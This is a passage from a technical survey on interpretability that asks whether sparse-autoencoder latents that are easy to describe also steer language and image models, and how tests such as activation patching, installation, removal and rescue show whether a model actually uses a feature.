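| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| UnCLIP | 11.9% | 14.4% |

In UnCLIP, latents with high description scores were less likely than the others to steer well. The difference from LLaVA may come from the scoring. In the LLaVA tests, both scores depend on the same label, so a bad label can lower both and create a slight positive correlation. For UnCLIP, the researchers compared the steered image with the 16 images that most activated the latent, so the label didn't affect the steering score.

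Latents that score low on both measures can still matter to the SAE. When the researchers switched off latents one at a time, removing one from the low–low group harmed the SAE's reconstruction about 11 times as much, on average, as removing one that was easy to describe but scored low on steering.

#### Concepts without a latent

A survey of latents can also miss concepts that have no latent. Of the 1,197 basic visual concepts, 96.3% matched a latent, but coverage was lower for longer lists. It was 72.8% for a list of 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet (the photographs used to train the SAE), 55.3% for another ImageNet-related list of 7,827 concepts, and 28.0% for 20,000 common English words.

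These figures probably overstate the gaps. Each latent gets only one label, so "sofa" could count as missing because "couch" fits the same latent slightly better. Even so, a large SAE may not have a unit for a particular concept.

Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 latents with the best combined scores and trained new units for missing concepts. The new units averaged higher than the retained latents on description (0.323 against 0.238) but lower on steering (0.219 against 0.252). The steering comparison favors the retained latents because the researchers had selected them partly for their steering scores.

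### AxBench: detecting a concept and producing it

The best-known comparison for language models is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from existing automatic descriptions of SAE latents. *AxBench* tests several methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two sizes of Gemma-2. The first task is to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The second is to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

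A language model judged each steered answer on how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F), with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 1 points on the three parts scores 1.2 overall, and a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. This prevents a method from succeeding by just repeating the target word. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and tested that strength on the other half.

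Detection scores in the table are the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
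| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE latents performed worse than simple baselines on both tasks. One of these baselines, the difference between averages, is computed the same way as White's smile vector. However, the success of prompting is not evidence against the latents' names because, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?*, the model was trained to follow prompts.

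The two rows for SAE latents give more direct evidence on whether description predicts steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but steered worse than either set of SAE latents.

One reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one number in the model equals the concept plus some noise, and a second number equals the noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept. SAEs allow for this difference by using encoder weights to detect and decoder weights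 to steer, but their training doesn't guarantee that the two have the same meaning.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They start from a latent's vocabulary projection and take the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list:

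$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here p is the token's probability after steering, r is its rank and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The full score subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, while those in middle layers scored low on both. A latent in layer 8 that was active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

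The input score measures whether a latent is active on the same tokens it promotes, so this result doesn't mean that latents with clear descriptions rarely steer. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". This latent would be easy to describe and might steer well, but its input score would be low.

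Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated test, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeated test, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The final scores are about three times those in AxBench, but selection accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any selection, three-quarters of the total improvement. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rise before selection. Selection also removes the rejected latents' concepts, whereas the LoRA scores cover all 500 concepts. Selected latents can therefore come close to LoRA on the concepts they steer well, but this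 does not help someone who needs to steer one of the removed concepts.

#### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of a latent and a tag, they tested how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They kept the 50 best pairs from each site and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

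Latents labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA at several of the sites, but not as well as prompting. The labelling method also filtered latents by output score, but removing that filter made only a modest difference. A good match with the inputs was therefore a useful guide to steering in this experiment.

This result is compatible with the weak correlation in the image encoder, because Kulkarni and colleagues compared all latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches to common topics. Wu and colleagues themselves partly blamed the automatic descriptions, which often focus on single tokens and miss broader ideas.

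Liu and colleagues use an AI agent to write separate descriptions of a latent's input and output, plus a third that explains how they are connected. The agent revises any description that fails its test. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had inputs and outputs with different meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, using other methods, had found differences in 59% of their sample. On AxBench, the agent's descriptions were better than the output score for choosing latents to steer with.

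### Ninety SAEs compared

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 of them on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's description score measured how accurately a language model could predict which new texts would activate its latents, given descriptions of those latents. Its steering score came from applying the AxBench procedure to 100 of its latents.

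To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the better descriptions also steers better. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Across the 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token (τ = 0.54). For SAEs with 520 or more, τ was close to zero or negative. The figures for each sparsity level are uncertain because each is based on only 15 SAEs.

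The correlation is between averages for whole SAEs, so we can't tell from it whether the easily described latents within an SAE are the ones that steer the model. One SAE could have better averages than another on both scores even if the two scores were unrelated among its own latents.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way of choosing latents. They amplify a latent and measure how much the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes. If that token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the change is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 ≈ 1.10. Latents that cause large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. On all three models, average steering scores were higher than with the output score:

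| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The new measure finds latents that have a strong effect, without using their descriptions. The AxBench judge then decides whether each latent's effect fits its description. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of high-change latents and kept the best-steering group for each SAE, which may have inflated the gains.

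After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that, among the most effective latents, descriptions do not predict how well the latents steer. But they compared the steering scores of the selected latents with a description score for the whole SAE, and the selected latents may have had better or worse descriptions than average. The result is good evidence against choosing an SAE by its description score, but weaker evidence about single latents.

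### Crowded directions need less steering

The SAE's weights might be a better guide to steering than descriptions are. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each latent's decoder direction is by its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors. They then steered latents related to refusal at up to eight strengths and recorded the lowest strength that raised the share of refused prompts by 10 percentage points.

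Latents in crowded areas generally needed weaker steering, and isolated latents needed stronger steering. The correlations below are between crowding and the required strength, for latents that reached the threshold:

| Model and layer | Correlation | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.546 | 73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.512 | 73 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.327 | 54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.288 | 88 |
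| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.220 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.188 | 300 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | about 0 | 98 |

The relationship also disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, near the end of the model, where steering often produced broken text. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the latents never reached the threshold. In Qwen3-8B, crowded latents were more likely to fail altogether, the opposite of the main pattern. Even where crowding predicted the order of the latents, it barely predicted the exact strength needed.

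Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one latent also activates its neighbors, much as moving a face's code along the age direction also moved it towards glasses. Neighbors that promote refusal would then add to the effect. Consistent with this, the neighbors of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction. But the closer alignment could also arise because latents that point towards refusal tend to have neighbors that do too.

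If the neighbors contribute, easy steering could be evidence against giving a latent a narrow name, because the effect would not come from that latent alone. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not, for 300 latents in each of four language models. Duan checked whether each latent changed the output in the same direction across contexts, and measured how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect.

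Statistics available before steering, including crowding, partly predicted both consistency and disturbance, but the best predictor differed by model. Crowding was the most useful in GPT-2-small, while the decoder direction's effect on token scores best predicted disturbance in Pythia-70M. When Duan used the predictions to choose new latents, the chosen ones were better on both measures in GPT-2-small, clearly better only on consistency in Pythia-70M, and better only on disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma-2-2B, they were partly better, and only on disturbance. These predictions can narrow a search, but a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

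### Poor units or poor metrics?

Random error in either score makes two properties look less related than they are. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each score's variance that are not error. Even if half the variance of both scores in Kulkarni and colleagues' main survey were error, the true correlation would be only about 0.15. Random error is therefore unlikely to hide a strong relationship, but systematic errors could.

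Judging a latent's output by a label based on its inputs causes a systematic error. The cat latent reliably steers towards affectionate words, but it would fail if the judge looked for cats. This error may account for some of the 19.9% of latents that Kulkarni and colleagues found easy to describe but hard to steer.

Steering scores also depend on the model that turns the steered values into an output. For 1,329 concepts that had trained units for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, Kulkarni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between steering scores in the two models. The two systems use different versions of CLIP and different layers, so the units were not identical. Still, a low steering score in one system is poor evidence that a concept's unit would fail in another.

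The judge can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several steered texts that matched or nearly matched the label, but the judge gave them 0 points for the concept. The total score is a harmonic mean, so such a mistake makes it 0 even if the text is otherwise perfect.

Steering strength also matters. Kulkarni and colleagues used the same fixed value for every latent, although the latents in Khan and colleagues' experiments needed quite different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that strength can also change the kind of effect a latent has. In Qwen3-1.7B, a latent labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself was associated with such disclaimers in 87.5% of unsteered answers to questions about the model's identity. Raising the latent by 500 replaced many of the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher,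 and raising it by 1,000 removed them entirely. A test at one strength would have missed this change. A search through 50 latents in the same model found no other coherent example, but this doesn't show that such switches are rare, because the model's text degraded before the strength was high enough to change its style.

Metrics can also make steering look better than it is. The usual checks for broken text detect loops and abnormal length, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found cases where they missed a drop in the variety of words to a third of its normal level. Scoring latents one at a time can also hide their joint effects. Suppressing any one of three latents left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of their content with placeholders.

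These faults make it hard to say what share of latents steer, but they don't explain the whole gap. In AxBench, the linear classifier and the difference between averages detected concepts almost equally well, with scores of 0.940 and 0.942. Their steering scores were 0.098 and 0.239, even though the same judge tested both on the same concepts, with a strength chosen separately for each.

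## Tests of whether the model itself uses the feature

Raising one SAE latent may make a language model decline more questions about films, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the latent to recognize unfamiliar films. Without steering, the model may use other signals, and the latent may have this effect only at values it never takes on ordinary inputs. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers set it to a value it takes naturally and compare the effect with the normal difference in how often the model declines questions about familiar and unfamiliar films.

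### The unknown-entity latent

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a latent in Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent in each category, they subtracted the share of known entities that activated it from the share of unknown entities that did. They then chose the latent whose smallest difference across the four categories was largest. It is active on the invented title "20 Angry Men", while a counterpart for known entities is active on "12 Angry Men".

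Adding the latent's direction to the residual stream of the chat version of the model, at about twice the stream's own length, made the model refuse nearly every question about unknown entities. In another test, editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. This reduction is evidence that the model uses the direction, although the edit also removes anything else that points partly the same way.

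Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, at the lower end of the published range of steering strengths. They counted a response as an abstention if it gave no real answer because the model declined, expressed doubt, claimed to be unable to answer or rejected the question's premise. With steering, abstentions rose from 33% to 79% of responses. Under the original study's rule, which searches for set phrases, the steered figure would have been 92%.

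Steering took the latent far outside its natural range. On a new set of 400 questions, its value without steering was never above 31.7, and the published steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li set it to fixed values on these questions, editing only the last token of the entity's name:

| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values | 38.5% |
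| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised it by 12 points, much less than the 46 points from the published steering. That steering also edited every token from the name to the end of the prompt, so its strength was probably not the only reason for its large effect. Che and Li did not test natural values across all those tokens.

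### Why a natural value may do little

Steering a unit far outside its ordinary range may trigger computation that never occurs in normal use. Suppose that a later neuron promotes refusals, but only when the latent's value is above 50. Steering the latent to 118 would then produce refusals through a neuron that its natural values never activate.

Other explanations are compatible with the latent's name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAE latents in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that changing a latent typically gave interesting results only at values outside its observed range. The researchers suspected that this was because they changed one latent at a time, while related latents normally become active together. The unknown-entity latent could likewise be a real part of the model's signal but too small to change the answer alone. *Language Model Activations Inhabit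 Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull edited activations back towards natural ones. If so, a small edit could fade even if the model uses the feature.

But small edits don't always fade. As a control, Che and Li fitted a direction that separates prompts telling the model to refuse from prompts telling it to answer. They then set the model's position along this direction, at a single token, to the average for refusal prompts. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. The control doesn't rule out that a latent needs the latents that usually accompany it, because a fitted direction can combine the effects of many latents.

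A test of the known-entity latent shows more directly that one latent can hold too little of the signal. The same video game can appear in a question as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the latent's value. Che and Li copied the model's whole residual state at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, which raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The residual state at the name therefore contained the useful information, but this latent alone did not supply it.

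### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests use matched pairs of inputs. In the entity experiments, the comparison input c<sub>0</sub> asks about a known entity and the target input c<sub>1</sub> asks about an unknown one. The feature naturally has the value Z<sub>0</sub> on the first and Z<sub>1</sub> on the second. Let B<sub>01</sub> be the average behavior on input c<sub>0</sub> when the experimenter gives the feature the value Z<sub>1</sub>, and likewise for the other combinations, with the input's number first and the value's second. The natural contrast is the difference in average behavior without any mismatch between input and value:

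$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target input. Their effects, as fractions of the natural contrast, are

$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a model abstains on 30% of questions about known entities and 80% of questions about unknown ones, a contrast of 50 points. If installation raises abstention on known entities from 30% to 40%, its fraction is 10/50 = 0.2. If removal lowers abstention on unknown entities from 80% to 60%, its fraction is 20/50 = 0.4.

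Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behavior. The experimenter keeps this edit in place but restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer. If B<sub>edit</sub> is the average behavior after the earlier edit and B<sub>restored</sub> is the average after restoration, the fraction of the damage repaired is

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{B_{\text{restored}} - B_{\text{edit}}}{B_{11} - B_{\text{edit}}}.$$

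In the example, if an earlier edit lowers abstention on unknown entities from 80% to 40% and restoring the feature raises it to 50%, the rescue recovers 10 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 0.25 of the loss.

Installation measures sufficiency, while removal and rescue measure use. Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because each test can miss a feature that the model relies on. Removal can miss a feature that has a backup, although rescue may still detect it. Rescue can miss a feature when the behavior depends on several components at once, because restoring one does not repair the behavior, though removing one still breaks it.

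### A weak latent and a strong set of latents

As a positive case, Che and Li tested a set of 147 SAE latents in Pythia-70M that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They measured this preference as the score of the singular verb minus the score of the plural verb. They also tested directions in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B equal to the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities.

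| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement latents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |

For the unknown-entity latent, the natural contrast in abstention was 27.7 points, but installing the matched values raised abstention by only 3.4 points. With 148 pairs, the 95% interval for the fraction of the contrast reproduced runs from −0.10 to 0.34. At its natural values, the latent may therefore have no effect or may account for up to about a third of the contrast, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

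The agreement latents passed all three tests. Che and Li tested them on 232 sentence pairs whose nouns had played no part in selecting the latents. The average score difference was −3.21 on plural subjects and 4.10 on singular ones. Replacing the latents' values in the plural sentences with those from the singular sentences raised the average to 3.71, and the model then scored the singular verb higher in 229 of the 232 pairs. Random sets with the same number of latents and similar activation rates changed the score difference by at most 0.65.

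This success shows that the tests can detect a feature that matters. But the experimenters changed all 147 latents together, across six places in the model, so the result isn't evidence that any one of them matters alone. The contrast with the entity latents is therefore partly between a large set and a single unit. An interpretation of a single agreement latent would need its own test.

The two known–unknown directions show why sufficiency and use need separate tests. In Llama, installing the direction's value raised abstention on known entities from 30% to 70%, close to the natural 75% for unknown ones. Removing it from the unknown prompts lowered abstention by only 3 points, possibly because the model can still detect unknown entities in another way. The weak rescue is harder to interpret because the earlier edit changed abstention by only 12.5 points. In Gemma, removal had a large effect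 while installation and rescue had small ones, as would happen if the model needed both this direction and something else.

### Where and how the experimenter writes the value

Intervening at only one token can understate a direction's effect on the whole computation. In Che and Li's control, removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. This helps reconcile their results with those of Ferrando and colleagues, whose weight edit also acted throughout the model. The unknown-entity direction could matter across many layers and tokens even though the latent's value at one token has little effect.

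Setting a latent to a value is also less simple than it sounds, because the latent is not part of the original model. The experimenter has to change the residual stream r. For a set of latents, one rule adds their decoder directions in proportion to the requested changes:

$$r' = r + D_S(a^{\ast} - a)$$

The columns of D<sub>S</sub> are the directions of the chosen latents, a lists their current values and a\* lists the requested ones. Applying the SAE's encoder to r′ may not return exactly a\*, because the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. For the unknown-entity latent, adding 1 unit along the decoder direction raised the encoder's output by only about 0.28. Che and Li corrected for this by making a change about 3.5 times as large, so the residual stream could be unnatural even when the encoder's output was natural.

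With the agreement latents, they compared this rule with one that searches for a residual-stream change that makes the encoder return almost exactly the requested values. The more exact rule gave lower fractions for installation (0.80 instead of 0.95) and rescue (0.56 instead of 0.88). Later layers read the residual stream rather than the encoder's output, so matching the requested values more closely in the SAE can make the change work less well in the model.

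Che and Li acknowledge that a feature value can be natural on its own but unnatural in combination with the rest of the residual stream. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can produce. Their result holds for small steering vectors as well as large ones, so it doesn't measure how unusual a particular edit is.

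### Does the next step use the edited value?

Installation compares the size of a change in behavior with the natural difference. A more demanding test is whether the model then uses the new value in its computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task whose next step has a known correct result.

Their models read a series of moves and wrote down the state after each one. One version of the task has the same structure as turning and flipping a square tile, where the order of a turn and a flip can change the result. Part of the state is a yes-or-no bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text alone. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited state, even though the text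 still shows the original.

When the original and edited states led to different results, the model followed the edited state 91% of the time in the tile version and 80% of the time in another version. Edits of the same kind in random directions produced about 2% agreement. When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. The edit therefore gave the model a state to compute with, rather than pushing it towards one answer.

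Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a "function vector", a direction made by averaging the outputs of selected parts of the model on correct examples. Steering produced the target state 64% of the time in the version where the first edit had worked 80% of the time. But at most about 13% of the steering vector, measured by squared length, lay in the part of the residual stream where the first edit had worked. Similar outputs can therefore come from different internal changes, though the researchers leave open the possibility that later layers convert the steering vector into the same representation of the bit.

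They also studied steering on ordinary language tasks, one in Qwen (changing verbs to the past tense) and one in Llama (translating English into Spanish). Each prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The table compares ways of restoring the correct behavior, as a share of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one:

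| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | Less than 2% | Less than 2% |
| Add the effective steering vector | 54% | 82% |

The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had little effect when the researchers reduced them to natural size. But even the full natural activation did almost nothing when used at a single layer, so a weak effect at natural size does not show that the vector points in the wrong direction. The model may need the right activations at several layers. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how common the pattern is.

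### The subspace illusion

Copying a natural value rather than a huge one does not remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how it can activate a route that neither of the original inputs used. Their method, called activation patching, takes a value from input A and puts it into a run on input B. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one computes

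$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v,$$

where h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are the activations on the two inputs. The patched activation has A's value along v and keeps B's values in all directions at right angles to v.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and later layers take input only from the second. The activations are (1, 0) for a smiling face and (−1, 0) for an unsmiling one. The first neuron tracks smiling but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for both faces, so this layer contributes nothing to the difference between the two faces.

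Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the difference is √2, and the patch gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second neuron is now active, although it was silent for both A and B. If its output adds a smile, the patch makes the face smile, and v looks like the model's smile direction. The patch creates an unnatural combination of activations, even though the value along v is natural because it comes from A.

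The same layer can also be described using the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both follow smiling, and their effects on the second neuron normally cancel, but patching along only one of them stops the cancellation. The same problem could occur with individual neurons. If two neurons add opposite vectors, patching one would change the output even though the pair normally has no combined effect.

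#### A case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small using unfinished sentences that name two people, then repeat one name as the giver of something and stop before the receiver's name. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" should end with "Mary". The model has to keep track of which name came first. The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream to switch this information when patched, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would remove the average preference, and a larger one would reverse it.

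| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that later components for choosing the name can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that the MLP's outgoing weights ignore was removed. Copying the whole activation made the preference for the right name slightly stronger. Both results match the two-neuron example. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for such directions in the residual stream, which all the information at a token must pass through, and checking them with more than the final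 output. Che and Li's edits are in the residual stream, so this problem is less likely but still possible.

#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They note that the MLP patch switched only about 4% of answers, and they count this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components can contribute to one signal.

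Wu and colleagues' main objection concerns a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value appears to transmit the input. But most of the effect of patching along the third value's direction disappears if one removes the part that the output weights ignore and patches with what is left. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

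This calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. However, the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so one can conclude little about GPT-2 from the example.

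Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that cancel each other. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The disagreement is mostly about whether a hidden ability to affect the output counts as part of the model's mechanism. The result from patching the whole activation is strong evidence against the narrower claim that this MLP normally supplies the name's position.

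### What one can say about a steerable unit

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung, association, concerns which things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

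The unknown-entity latent can serve as an example:

| Rung | A statement of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The latent tends to be higher for unknown entities than for known ones. | Whether the latent affects the answer |
| Intervention | Adding this much of its direction at these tokens makes Gemma abstain more often on these questions. | Whether the model normally abstains because of the latent, and whether other units could do the same |
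| Counterfactual | Gemma would have answered this question if the latent had been lower. | Whether the same is true of other questions |

Steering supports a claim about what happens when the latent is changed. Joshi and colleagues would call the latent a control handle, a weaker claim than calling it the model's variable for not knowing. The direction might mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that applies only to the tested prompts. Evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompt, and that later steps compute with the edited value, would support the stronger claim.

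Installation, removal and rescue are also interventions, but they improve on ordinary steering by using natural values and comparing the effect with a natural difference. Their fractions are averages over the tested pairs. A high installation fraction means that the feature is nearly enough to produce the behavior in those pairs, but other features might also be able to produce it.

A researcher can test a counterfactual statement by rerunning the same prompt with one value changed, but deciding what else should change with it is difficult. If the known-entity latent normally rises when the unknown-entity latent falls, a rerun that lowers the unknown-entity latent and holds the known-entity latent fixed tests a different counterfactual from one that lets it rise. Joshi and colleagues therefore require an explicit causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

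They also tested how closely researchers' wording follows the evidence, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Language models classified the methods and the wording. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method supports, as when researchers write that a model "encodes" a property because a classifier can detect it. The classification ignored hedges such as "may". Treating some common phrases as convention lowered the figure to 47%. Agreement among the seven language models that repeated the classification was only moderate. The study measures how readers could interpret the claims and doesn't show how many of the findings are wrong.

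## Random networks and repeated training as controls

A method for interpreting units can produce a convincing name even when the model has learned nothing that matches it. Researchers check for this with two controls. The first applies the method to a network with random weights. If the units there are just as easy to describe, a good description is not evidence that the feature came from training. The second repeats the training with a different random seed. A unit that doesn't reappear may be the result of chance details of one run, such as the starting weights. Most of this work concerns SAEs, which can be retrained with little compute while the language model stays the same.

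### Describable latents in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a copy in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, replaced every weight matrix
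- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token
- a control in which the trained model received new random numbers at every token instead of its embedding, so the same word never looked the same twice

A language model described each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomized networks did relatively worse in the smallest models.

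The control's failure suggests that the random networks did so well because a random network still receives the same embedding each time a word occurs, and so responds to that word in a similar way. In one randomized network, a latent was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Such a latent is easy to describe, but the pattern comes from the text.

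A simplified calculation shows how this structure can survive random weights. Suppose that z lists which words or concepts are present, with zeros for nearly all of them, and that the columns of D are their directions. The input is then x = Dz, and multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

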